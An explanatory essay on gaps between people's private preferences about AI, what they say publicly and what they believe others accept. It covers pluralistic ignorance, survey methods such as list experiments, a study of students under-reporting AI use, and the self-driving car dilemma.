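# Gaps between what people want from AI and what they expect others to accept

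## Private preferences, public statements and beliefs about others

People's preferences about how companies and governments should build and use artificial intelligence (AI) may differ from what they think others will accept. A voter may want strict rules for AI but assume that most voters would find them excessive. A programmer may think a product isn't ready but assume that nobody else on the team minds. Social psychologists, political scientists and economists have studied such gaps for about a century, mostly outside computing, in areas such as race relations, religious communities, student drinking and climate change. The gaps matter for AI because the people who decide when to release a system, or how much to spend on making it safe, base their decisions partly on what they think others will tolerate.

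### Four quantities

Suppose an engineer at a company that trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots, wants six more weeks of testing before the next model is released. Most of her colleagues want this too, but she thinks most of them want to ship on time and would resent a delay, so she raises no objections when her manager asks for them at the release meeting.

An employee's *private preference* is what she wants when no one else will learn her answer. Her *public statement* is what she says or does where others can see it, including keeping quiet when a manager asks for objections. Her guess about her colleagues is a *second-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe, want or will accept. The fourth quantity is her colleagues' actual preferences, which she cannot observe directly.

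For a whole group, *actual support* is the percentage of members who favour something, and *perceived support* is the average of members' guesses at that percentage. The *perception gap* is perceived support minus actual support, in percentage points. If 70% of the staff favour a delay and their average guess is 30%, the gap is minus 40 points.

None of the four quantities fixes any of the others. The table below uses invented percentages for a testing team inside a larger company.

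| Situation | Team members who want a delay | Team members who say so | Team's average guess about the other staff | Other staff who want a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence despite known agreement | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Speaking up against imagined odds | 70% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Going along with a real majority | 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrongly assuming that the rest agree | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
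| Silence because of a mistake | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

In each of the first four situations, one number differs from the other three. For any two columns, at least one of these situations has different numbers in those two and matching numbers in the other two. The last situation is the engineer's story on a larger scale.

Someone sitting in the meeting could not tell whether people stayed silent despite knowing that others agreed with them or because they were mistaken about what others thought. In both cases, 30% of the team speak up for a delay, and true support among the other staff is 70%. Telling the team the true figure might change something if they were mistaken, but in the other case they would already know it. Most of the subject's practical interest comes from that difference.

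The table separates the team from the other staff so that all four columns can vary independently. When the whole company guesses about itself, the first and last columns are the same, because actual support is the sum of everyone's private preferences. The perception gap then measures how badly the company misjudges its own members. An executive's misjudgment of the company's customers can be measured in the same way, but it concerns a different group.

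### Pluralistic ignorance

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a shared, systematic error within a group about what its own members think. The name is slightly misleading, since the members are confident in their mistaken beliefs about what the group thinks, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research. The review also applies the term only to groups, so one person misjudging her peers does not count unless the other members share the error.

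Writers use "pluralistic ignorance" in a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, most members of a group privately reject a norm but think that most others accept it. Katz and Schanck's classic formula from 1938 is "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes". In the wide sense, any shared misjudgement of the group counts, whatever its direction and even if nobody mistakes a majority for a minority. Reed College's short explainer *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* uses the wide sense, in which members think that others in the group hold more extreme or less extreme views than they do.

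Suppose again that 70% of an AI company's staff would like slower releases. If they guess that only 30% do, the narrow sense applies, because a majority believes it is a minority. If they guess 55%, only the wide sense applies, because they are off by 15 points but still know which side is larger. The wide sense is easier to test, since it only requires comparing two numbers. The narrow sense has the more dramatic implication that a practice might survive with hardly anyone supporting it, and it takes more evidence to establish.

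In 1924 the psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions". He thought it arose because people need to know their peers' usual feelings and practices but have only limited and possibly misleading evidence to infer them from. The term "pluralistic ignorance" for this idea appeared in 1931, in a book Allport wrote with his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed college students and found that most white fraternity members claimed to have no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them. Other answers from the students who were open to admission showed that they believed they were in the minority.

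In a 1932 study, Schanck, another of Allport's students, interviewed members of a Baptist church in a town he called Elm Hollow. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on pluralistic ignorance, retells the case. One church leader, "Mrs. Salt", voiced strict views, and people rarely contradicted her in public. Members told Schanck in private that they were less strict than she was, but they assumed the rest of the congregation's views were much closer to hers.

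Few researchers took the idea up. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* counts 13 entries for the term in a psychology database over the first five decades, fewer than in 2022 alone. Interest revived with the study of American race relations in the 1970s, when O'Gorman, and Fields and Schuman, reported that white Americans who no longer supported segregation believed that most other white Americans still did. Because of this belief, they went along with segregation. Earlier work had mostly found that people underestimated how progressive their peers were, but Korte's 1972 study of Vassar College found that students overestimated how liberal theirs were. Korte attributed this to a loud and conspicuous minority of the most liberal students and faculty. The students need not have rejected liberal views themselves, so the finding fits the wide sense of pluralistic ignorance.

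Vassar and Elm Hollow illustrate one way such errors can arise, which is that people see an unrepresentative sample of their group because those who talk most differ from those who don't. The other way is that people can see the whole group, but everyone hides what they think. Latané and Darley proposed this in 1970 as one reason bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Each bystander looks calm while working out what to do, and takes the others' calm as a lack of concern.

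Miller and McFarland tested the second mechanism in the laboratory with an almost incomprehensible article. As Wardwell recounts, participants read it alone and could fetch the experimenter if they had any serious problem understanding it. They predicted that 37% of other participants would ask for help, but nobody did. In a second experiment, people read the article in groups of three to eight, and again nobody asked. When the experimenter had told participants they could ask, they rated their own understanding lower relative to the rest of their group than participants who had not been told this. Apparently they thought they had stayed silent out of embarrassment, while the others had stayed silent because they understood the article.

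A release meeting at an AI company works the same way. The engineer knows why she kept quiet but not why her colleagues did, so she assumes they have no concerns. She may also think her unease was visible, since people tend to overestimate how well others can read their feelings, a bias that Miller and McFarland called the illusion of transparency. If she thinks she looked worried and her colleagues did not, she will conclude that they weren't worried.

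### Drinking at Princeton

In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of student drinking at Princeton University. Alcohol was central to social life there. Most of the older students belonged to eating clubs, whose taprooms served free drinks three nights a week. Prentice and Miller suspected that many students had private doubts about the drinking but thought their peers had none.

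In the first study, 132 undergraduates rated, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of Princeton students and how comfortable they thought the average Princeton undergraduate felt. They also marked the range into which they thought half of all students would fall. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than they thought the average student was, and they thought other students' views were more uniform than they actually were, which is Allport's illusion of universality. The sample sizes and scales come from *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt three of the four studies to test whether language models can stand in for human participants.

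If the sample is representative, the average of students' ratings of their own comfort is the comfort of the average student. So if these ratings are systematically lower than their guesses about the average student, the students have either misjudged each other or misreported their own comfort.

The gap remained in the second study, with 242 students, where half rated others before themselves. Students had previously always answered the question about themselves first, which could have caused the gap. All 242 also rated their friends, and the gap held there too, which suggests that the vagueness of "the average student" did not cause it either.

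The third study followed second-year students for roughly eight weeks, from September to December. The men's private attitudes moved towards the position they mistakenly attributed to the average student, but the women's did not. So an imagined norm can become a real one, at least for some people, and the gap then closes because their private opinions have changed.

In their fourth study, Prentice and Miller asked 94 Princeton students about a recent ban on beer kegs, which was unpopular on campus. Students thought the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt out of step with other students were less willing to collect signatures or spend time protesting against the ban. They also expected to attend fewer class reunions and to be less likely to donate to the university. These findings are correlational, and the causation could run the other way, because a student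 who already felt detached from Princeton might both expect to skip reunions and imagine herself at odds with other students.

*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz (1986), in which students chose one of five statements to represent their own view of drinking and one to represent "the general campus attitude". Almost two thirds chose for themselves a moderate statement, which tolerated getting drunk occasionally as long as it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of those two for the campus. These figures don't strictly measure a perception gap, because nobody estimated a percentage. "The general campus attitude" could also mean the public atmosphere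 as easily as the sum of private opinions, and if students read it the first way, some of them may have been right.

Schroeder and Prentice specify that these studies concern an *injunctive norm*, which is what people in a group approve of, rather than a *descriptive norm*, which is what they do. The Princeton questions were about comfort, so the students' error was in judging what their peers approved of. Other researchers have found that students also misjudge how much their peers drink, which is an error about the descriptive norm. At an AI company, the descriptive norm might be that teams launch on the announced date, and the injunctive norm that a good colleague does not hold up a launch. Our engineer can check launch dates on a calendar, but she has to guess what her colleagues approve of. She could easily misjudge what they would forgive even if she is right about what they do.

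The Princeton results support the wide sense of pluralistic ignorance quite well, but the narrow sense goes further. Schroeder and Prentice make the narrower claim when they write that the norm guiding students' public behaviour lacks their private support. But a student who rates her own comfort at, say, 5 out of 10 and the average student's at 7 has not rejected the norm. The Perkins and Berkowitz survey comes closer to supporting the narrow sense, because most students chose a statement milder than the one that most attributed to the campus. Both sets of studies also rely on students' reports about themselves. If students adjusted their answers to look more responsible, that would account for some of the gap.

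### Preference falsification, the spiral of silence and false consensus

Several other ideas overlap with pluralistic ignorance, and it is easy to run them together.

*Preference falsification*, a term associated with the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly stating a preference other than one's private one because of social pressure. It differs from pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others think, and either can occur without the other. A team that dislikes a delay but speaks up for one, because it correctly sees that everyone else wants it, is falsifying its preferences without misjudging anyone. If a team wants a delay and argues for it while wrongly believing itself outnumbered, it misjudges the others but states its real preference.

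Hiding one's views and misreading the group often reinforce each other. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* points out that people who hide their views because they have misread the group then mislead whoever observes them. Many people also compromise by hinting at their views. Economists describe them as weighing the satisfaction of expressing a view against the harm to their reputation. An engineer might ask a mild question about test coverage instead of objecting outright, and leave the meeting thinking she had made her doubts clear. People who hint like this tend to overestimate how well others understood them.

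Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 account of the *spiral of silence* describes how such a situation can develop. A vocal minority comes to seem like the majority. Members of the real majority, thinking themselves outnumbered and afraid of isolation, fall silent or conform. After that, meeting more people doesn't correct the mistake, because they are already conforming. A spiral of silence is one process that can create and sustain pluralistic ignorance. Noelle-Neumann held that a spiral lasts only for a limited time.

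The *false consensus effect* is the tendency to overestimate how much other people resemble oneself. The standard demonstration comes from Ross and colleagues in 1977. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, 504 Stanford undergraduates in three questionnaire studies made a choice, such as whether to agree to a hypothetical request involving a sandwich board, and estimated what share of their peers would choose the same. Students who made a given choice tended to give higher estimates of how common it was than students who chose the opposite.

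This sounds like the reverse of pluralistic ignorance, but the two can occur together, because they show up in different features of the same data. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their estimates. Pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the average estimate and the truth. Suppose that 60% of a company's staff favour slower releases:

- Supporters guess 70% on average and opponents guess 45%. The average over the whole staff is exactly 60%. There is clear false consensus and no perception gap.
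- Supporters guess 45% and opponents guess 20%. The average is 35%. Supporters still guess 25 points higher than opponents, so the false consensus is as strong as before, but now the company also underestimates itself by 25 points.

The false consensus effect is also a reason for caution when people claim that a silent majority agrees with them. An engineer who wants slower releases is likely to feel sure that her quiet colleagues want them too, whether or not they do. She may be right, but her confidence isn't much evidence either way.

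People may also simply disagree. If half the staff want a delay, half don't, and everybody knows it, nobody has misjudged anyone. The same is true when someone correctly believes that others disapprove. Suppose only 20% of the engineer's colleagues want the six weeks, and she guesses 20%. She keeps quiet because she knows she is outnumbered. The meeting looks the same as in the original story, but there is no hidden majority, and publishing the true figure would probably make her less inclined to speak. People can't tell from silence alone which of these situations they are in. Someone has to find out what people privately want and, separately, what they think the others want.

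### Some harder cases

The definitions have to apply to situations at AI companies, which are more complicated than a fraternity vote or a ban on beer kegs.

In a hypothetical company where enthusiasts for rapid release dominate the staff chat, 60% of staff favour rapid release, but their average guess is that 85% do. This gap of plus 25 points is pluralistic ignorance in the wide sense and resembles what Korte found at Vassar. It does not fit the narrow sense, because most staff do support the prevailing view, so the company is not acting against their wishes. The error might still matter because the 40% who have doubts think they are only 15%, and may well argue less than they would if they knew how many colleagues shared their worry.

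Whether a perception gap appears can depend on the exact question. Suppose that most engineers would oppose a six-week delay if rival companies carried on as normal, but would welcome one if the rivals delayed too. If asked whether their company should delay on its own, most would say no and expect their colleagues to say no, so there would be no perception gap. If the same engineers were asked whether they would favour a delay that rivals matched, 80% might say yes but guess that only 40% of their colleagues would, a gap of minus 40 points. It therefore makes little sense to say that a company is pluralistically ignorant about slowing down without naming the exact proposal. This matters a good deal for AI, where many preferences depend on what competitors do, and where the choice may be an assurance game (each party prefers to cooperate provided enough others do) or a prisoner's dilemma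 (each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do).

In the last case, everyone knows what the group wants and still says nothing. For example, an anonymous poll of ten people working on a release finds that eight want to delay it. Each of the ten receives the result by private email and doesn't know that anyone else has received it. Each of the eight assumes that the others who want a delay haven't seen the result, still think they are outnumbered, and will therefore stay quiet. Nobody speaks up, because each expects to be the only one.

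Each person is mistaken about what the others believe, but there is no pluralistic ignorance here about what people want. The team lacks *common knowledge*, which is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. The manager could create it by reading the poll result aloud at the meeting, even though all ten people have already read it.

Even if she does read it aloud, the eight may stay silent again if everyone also knows that the head of the company punishes whoever objects first. This time, nobody is wrong about what the others want or believe. They are keeping their preferences to themselves because they correctly expect the first person who objects to be punished. Better information about one another would not help this team, but a rule protecting that person might.

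## How the gaps are measured

What people privately want and what they think others want are both hard to measure. People may not be fully candid about what they want, and many have no idea what others want but will give a number when asked. Either problem can create a gap in the results that doesn't exist in the group.

### Rating oneself and the average member

The simplest method, which Prentice and Miller used at Princeton, is to have people rate themselves and the average member of their group on the same scale. It is cheap and easy to understand, but the result comes in scale points, which don't convert into percentages. Suppose the staff of an AI company rate their own wish for slower releases at 5 out of 10 on average, and the average colleague's at 3. Everyone might have rated their own wish at 5, or half might have chosen 1 and half 9, in which case many people would fight for a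 delay and nobody would resemble the "average colleague". People also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. One way to correct for this is to have everyone also rate the same few hypothetical cases, which shows how each person uses the scale. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of how the wish to look good distorts surveys, describes this technique as "anchoring vignettes".

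The comparison reveals little about any one person, since someone who rates herself below the average may be right. The Phoenix Center makes a similar point about workers who think AI threatens jobs in general more than their own. Some of these workers may really be less exposed, and nobody has yet observed the true risk, so they are not necessarily being optimistic.

### Estimating a percentage

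Asking for percentages gives a perception gap directly. At the AI company it would work like this:

1. Ask a representative sample of staff, in private, whether they would favour delaying the next release by six weeks.
2. Ask them what percentage of the staff would say yes.
3. Pay a small bonus to anyone whose guess falls within, say, five points of the survey result.
4. Subtract the survey result from the average guess.

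Researchers have often used this method and similar ones. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) covers 81 papers, mostly from economics, that measured people's beliefs about others. Many asked for shares, some asked for ratings or amounts, and only some paid for accuracy. Bursztyn and Yang counted a belief as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that standard, only 20% of the beliefs in their main analysis were ones that more than half of respondents got right. They conclude that measurement error alone does not explain the misperceptions. But where the beliefs concern other people's opinions, the "truth" is itself a survey result, so its accuracy depends on how accurately people report their own opinions.

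Researchers pay for accurate answers so that people try harder and don't use the question to make a point. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues report that paying for accuracy narrowed the gap between American partisans' beliefs about unemployment, though in other studies it did not change beliefs about COVID-19. More elaborate payment rules can make answers less accurate. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, tested a popular rule under which a more accurate answer improves the chance of winning a prize. Participants knew the true probability that they had to report, but when the researchers explained the incentives clearly, error rates rose above 40%.

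Paying people a bonus for matching the survey result also makes their guesses refer to the same thing as the survey, which is what people say when asked. Suppose 70% of the staff privately want the delay but only 50% will admit it on a form. An employee who knows both figures should guess 50 to win the bonus. Without the bonus, she might guess 70, and the researcher would record a 20-point overestimate even though she was exactly right about what her colleagues want.

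Researchers can estimate this difference without paying anyone. In earlier studies by Bursztyn and co-authors, some participants estimated how far others "would say that they agree" with a policy, and the rest estimated how far others "would truly agree". The two sets of answers differed little, which Bursztyn and co-authors take as a sign that people in those settings weren't hiding their views much.

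### When people answer 50

Uncertainty alone can produce a perception gap. Suppose that 80% of the staff favour a delay. Of those who estimate this figure, 40% have no idea and write "50", and the other 60% give answers that average exactly 80. Perceived support is then

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68%.

This is a perception gap of minus 12 points, even though the respondents who have a view about their colleagues are right on average. More generally, if a share *u* of respondents answer 50 and the rest are right on average, the gap is *u* × (50 − actual support). If actual support is 20% and the same share answer 50, perceived support is 32% and the gap is plus 12. A survey that asked only about popular AI policies could therefore find that people underestimate support for every one of them, and this would look like a finding about AI.

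*Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs* (Carlson and Hill, 2021) gives some idea of how strong the pull towards the middle can be. The researchers recruited 3,253 American adults and matched each with four real voters from a national election survey. Participants estimated the probability that each voter had chosen Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton in 2016, first knowing nothing about the voter and then after learning each of four facts, such as the voter's state or party. Two thirds of participants could earn ten cents per answer for accuracy.

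On average, participants put the probability that someone had voted for Trump at about 70% for combinations of facts where nearly everyone had, and at about 30% where almost nobody had. On a straight line between those two points, an actual share of 80% would draw an average answer of 62%, a gap of minus 18 points. Carlson and Hill note that other studies report misperceptions of around 20 points. Their own participants overestimated Trump's support by only 2.3 points overall, but the real vote was split almost evenly, so a pull towards 50% would hardly show in the total. Participants were also judging individual strangers rather than a whole group, so the pull may not be equally strong when people estimate a percentage of their colleagues.

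An engineer who is unsure whether a colleague agrees with her, and puts the chance at 50%, may keep quiet, even though she would speak up if she knew that 80% of her colleagues agreed. A study that reports only averages would make it look as if she wrongly believed her colleagues were against her, when she was only unsure.

Researchers can check whether people are guessing 50% because they are unsure by publishing the whole distribution of guesses, which would show a spike at 50%, or by asking people how sure they are. They can also ask about both popular and unpopular proposals. If people underestimate support for the popular ones and overestimate it for the unpopular ones, uncertainty is a likely cause. Guesses of 50% can't by themselves bring the average guess for a majority view below 50%. If 70% of a company want slower releases and the average guess is 30%, some people must actually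 believe that support is lower than it is.

### The wording of the question

The size and even the direction of a perception gap can depend on the wording of the question used to measure what people actually think. The polling organisations Pew Research Center and Ipsos both asked about feelings towards AI in 2025. Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Ipsos asks people in many countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited, so people can agree with both.

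Suppose that in a public of 100 people, 40 are only worried about AI, 10 are only excited, 40 are equally worried and excited, and 10 feel little of either. A survey that asks about each feeling separately would find that 80% are nervous and 50% are excited. A survey that asks people which feeling is stronger would find that 40% are more concerned and 10% are more excited, with everyone else picking "equally". A headline could accurately report either that half the public is excited about AI or that one person in ten is more excited than concerned.

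Suppose a researcher asks these people what percentage of the public is worried about AI, and the average guess is 60%. That guess is 20 points too low when compared with the separate items, but 20 points too high when compared with the single comparison. A study therefore can't check people's guesses against a poll that asked about something slightly different. The question about oneself and the question about others have to match word for word, and ideally the same group answers both in the same month.

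### What people will admit

Even when a question is well worded, people may not be willing to say what they think. *Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. Bursztyn and colleagues trace it to fear of material consequences, worry about what others will think, and the wish to think well of oneself. An engineer at the AI company might suspect that management can trace her answer, or that the researcher will think her timid. She might also not want to admit to herself that she is helping to rush out a product she has doubts about. A promise of anonymity could ease the first two worries but not the last.

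The best evidence on the size of the bias comes from studies that check each person's answer against a record. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of the firms that had evaded tax denied it. In Norway, people's answers about whether they had voted matched the official register 96% of the time. When researchers there randomly assigned people to a telephone or web interview about a local election, 4.2% of those on the phone falsely said they had voted, compared with 2.8% of those online. *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, an analysis of three decades of list experiments (a method explained below), found that the bias was often less than 10 percentage points.

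Whether people overstate or understate their views and behavior depends on who is listening. Staff at a company that pushes them to use AI may overstate how much they use it, while students whose lecturers forbid it may understate their use. Employees of an AI developer could plausibly feel pressure to exaggerate either their enthusiasm for speed or their worry about safety, depending on their team.

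### The list experiment

A *list experiment* lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without admitting to it individually. The researcher splits the staff at random into two groups. The control group sees three harmless statements:

- I prefer meetings in the morning.
- I work from home at least one day a week.
- I would like the canteen to stay open later.

The treatment group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "I think we should delay the next release." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones.

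Suppose the control group averages 1.9 and the treatment group averages 2.5. Because staff were randomly assigned to the lists, the harmless statements should contribute 1.9 in both groups. The extra 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, so an estimated 60% of the staff want a delay. If only 40% say so when asked directly, the difference suggests that 20% of the staff conceal that view.

The estimate assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the harmless ones, and that people count honestly and correctly. Anyone who answers "four" also reveals that the sensitive statement applies to them, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

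The method also needs a lot of people. If 1,000 employees take part, 500 on each list, and the standard deviation of the counts is about 0.9 in both groups, the 95% confidence interval around the 60% runs from about 49% to 71%. If another 1,000 employees were asked directly, the interval around the 40% would run from about 37% to 43%. The 20 points of concealment could then be anything from about 8 to 32. Many AI companies don't have 2,000 employees to survey, and one that does would still get an imprecise estimate.

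List experiments usually produce higher figures than direct questions for things that people want to hide, but the higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had checked the method against individual records, and in both it was less accurate than asking directly. In the Ugandan tax study, about 18% of reports of evasion were false under the list method, compared with 5% under direct questioning, probably because the task confused people. In a study of voter turnout, respondents seem to have written down a plausible number without counting.

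Careless answers of that kind can make people seem to be hiding a view when they aren't. People who pick a number near the middle will average about 1.5 for a list of three and 2 for a list of four, a difference of half a point whatever their views. If a fifth of the staff answered this way and nobody wanted a delay, the experiment would still produce an estimate that 10% did.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment to ask Vietnamese undergraduates about cheating with AI chatbots. The estimated prevalence was almost three times the rate students admitted when asked directly. Some of that difference probably reflects students' reluctance to admit cheating, but without records of what they did, nobody can say how much of it came from miscounting.

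*Randomised response* uses chance to hide individual answers. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" if it lands tails. If 20 people in 100 say "no", all 20 must have tossed heads. About 50 people will have tossed heads, so about 30 of them, or 60%, truthfully answered "yes". Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the technique performs poorly in many settings. In one set of experiments, at least 79% of participants said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the technique to keep their answers anonymous.

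Neither technique measures second-order beliefs. A list experiment can improve the estimate of actual support, but researchers still have to ask people what they think others want.

### Asking about friends instead

In *indirect questioning*, researchers ask people about their peers to learn about the respondents themselves. The questions resemble those in the percentage method, but the purpose is nearly the opposite. A student who won't admit to something may readily say that her friends do it, and if everyone says "not me, but all my friends", the researcher infers that everyone is doing it.

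The inference assumes that people's reports about their peers are accurate, or at least reflect the respondents' own behaviour. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this assumption fails under pluralistic ignorance.

The best-known use of the method on AI is a survey at the University of Chicago. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, wanted to know why surveys of AI use in similar settings disagreed by as much as 40 percentage points. They asked 338 undergraduates from all years, in the sciences and humanities, whether they used AI, which systems they used, and on how many days a week, then asked the same questions about their peers. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas said that the most common answer for students' own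 use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed the 60% and 90% figures to a separate sample (98 undergraduates, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet) and asked them to explain the gap in their own words. Most attributed it to shame. Respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you were "lazy" or couldn't do coursework independently, and one thought that students feared being expelled. *Underreporting of AI Use* concludes that social desirability bias is a key cause of the gap, which would mean that surveys underestimate how much students use AI. Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, though he accepts that only data on actual use could confirm it.

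A researcher who studies social norms could conclude from the same numbers that Chicago students overestimate how much their peers use AI. Prentice and Miller interpreted their drinking surveys this way. The Chicago researchers mention this possibility. AI is conspicuous on campus, and one respondent in the follow-up thought a small group of heavy users had given everyone else the wrong impression.

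Simple algebra shows why the survey can't decide between the two. Let *T* be the percentage of students who really use AI. Then

90 − 60 = (*T* − 60) + (90 − *T*).

The first bracket is concealment, and the second is the perception gap. Every value of *T* fits the data equally well. If *T* is 90, students are hiding their own use and judging their peers correctly. If *T* is 60, they are telling the truth about themselves and overestimating their peers by 30 points. If *T* is 75, concealment and the perception gap each account for 15 points.

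The 90% may not be students' estimate of how many of their peers use AI. The University of Chicago's account of the study argues that the two figures should match, because every student belongs to the same population as her peers. But in the podcast, Imas describes a yes-or-no question about a "representative friend", and The Hechinger Report writes that 90% of students believed "the average student on campus" used AI. Suppose 60% of students use AI and everyone knows it. They could all reasonably say that the average student uses AI, since most do. The peer figure would then be 100%, even though everyone answered honestly and correctly.

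The question about days per week also shows a gap and is less open to this objection. However, the reported comparison is between the most common answer for oneself and the median answer for peers. If 45% of students chose zero to one day for themselves, 15% chose two to three and 40% chose four or more, the median for their own use would be two to three days, and the gap between the medians would be smaller than the reported one.

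The follow-up survey is weaker evidence than it looks because the 98 students had no access to anyone's real behaviour. If Chicago students do overestimate their peers' use, those in the follow-up probably do too. They would find the 90% figure believable and conclude that the 60% figure was low because students lied. Their explanations show that AI use carries a stigma on campus, but not how many students lied because of it.

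Evidence from other universities gives some support to the idea that Chicago students underreported their AI use. In a Harvard survey, 87.5% of respondents said they used generative AI, according to The Decoder, a news site. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) reports that 84% of students at an unnamed university used it at least once a week in spring 2026. If Chicago students are anything like these, more than 60% of them probably use AI. But students elsewhere were evidently willing to admit it, so it is a little odd that shame would lower the Chicago figure by as much as 30 points. The surveys also took place at different times, and AI use among students has been changing quickly. Chicago students probably underreported their use to some extent, but how much is a guess.

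Imas also mentions a colleague who ran her students' take-home assignments through an AI detector, which classed 40% of them as entirely AI-generated. That figure excludes students who used AI for only part of the work, so overall use could be 60% or 90%.

### What would settle it

Usage logs would show how many students actually use AI. With students' consent, researchers could record how often a random sample opened AI tools on their laptops and phones, and compare each student's log with what that student reported. The share of users who denied using AI would measure concealment. Students would also estimate, this time as a percentage, how many students use AI, and the difference between their estimates and actual use would measure the perception gap. The logs would need to cover private accounts as well as university ones, and students with less to hide might be more likely to take part.

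Researchers could do this more cheaply, without logs, by paying students to guess what percentage of their classmates *said in the survey* that they used AI. Students who judged their classmates well and knew that many would lie would guess about 60%. Students who still guessed 90% would have misjudged either how many of their classmates use AI or how many of those users admit it.

Opinions are harder to measure, because no log records what an engineer privately thinks about a release date. The closest substitute is behaviour that nobody can trace to an individual. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a study that measured political opinions with anonymous online petitions. The researchers could see how many people in each group had signed, but not who they were. An AI company could run a similar petition for a six-week delay and ask its staff beforehand how many signatures they expect.

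## Accepting AI for others but not for oneself

A *self-other difference* is a difference between what a person accepts or expects for themselves and for other people. It doesn't require a mistaken belief about anyone. An engineer could predict exactly how many of her colleagues would sign a petition and still want one thing for them and another for herself. In survey results, a self-other difference can look like a perception gap, because both compare answers about oneself with answers about others. But if no one is mistaken, telling people what others think won't remove the difference.

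### The self-driving car dilemma

The best-known early example in research on AI is *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* the following year. It reports six online surveys of US residents on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants were paid 25 cents each and considered a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. For example, it can stay on course and kill ten pedestrians, or swerve and kill its own passenger.

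In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

Participants were less willing to buy such a car themselves. In the third survey, 259 people rated, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to buy each type. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to save more people. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between algorithms, first by how moral the algorithms were, then by how comfortable participants were with other people's cars using them, and finally by how likely participants were to buy cars that used them. An algorithm that killed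 its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for the participant's own. This is the most direct comparison in the six surveys, since the same people judged the same algorithm for others and for themselves, and the gap was smaller than in the third survey.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how someone could hold both views without being confused. Suppose a city has a million residents, who all ride and walk equally often. Over some period, the city's cars face ten situations where either one passenger or ten pedestrians must die. The table gives each resident's risk of death, in chances per million.

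| Her own car | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 10 | 110 |
| Protects its passenger | 0 | 100 |

A protective car lowers her own risk by 10 in a million, whatever the others buy. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 100 in a million, compared with 10 if everyone buys the casualty-minimising car. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if she knew what every other resident wanted, she would still be safest in the protective car, so correcting her beliefs about what they want wouldn't close the gap. That correction might help with people who would buy the casualty-minimising car if most others did, but the surveys don't show how many such people there are.

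The usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is a rule that binds everyone. In the model, a law requiring casualty-minimising cars would cut each resident's risk from 100 in a million to 10, so every resident should vote for it. But the survey participants mostly didn't want such a law. Among 376 people in the fifth survey, average agreement with enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying an unregulated car at a median of 59 out of 100, compared with 21 for a regulated one. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation could increase deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of cars that might eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents.

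The model doesn't explain why people resist the law. Some may not trust the government to make the decision. Some may be comparing the regulated car with the one they drive now, in which they make the choice themselves. Others may have called the sacrifice moral because that seemed the respectable answer, without much wanting it for anyone.

*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys like these because they may not reflect the real situation. Participants weren't choosing a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues also say that the gap in buying intentions reflects public feeling about a very new issue and may not last.

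*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) objects that participants in the third survey who imagined themselves alone in the car still slightly preferred to buy the casualty-minimising one, and that most cars on the road carry only a driver. People would then be reluctant to buy such a car mostly because of trips with others. This is a fair correction to the claim that people want these cars for everyone but themselves. However, a household often uses the same car for commuting and taking the children to school, so it may choose its car with family trips in mind. Even people who imagined riding alone tended to oppose regulation.

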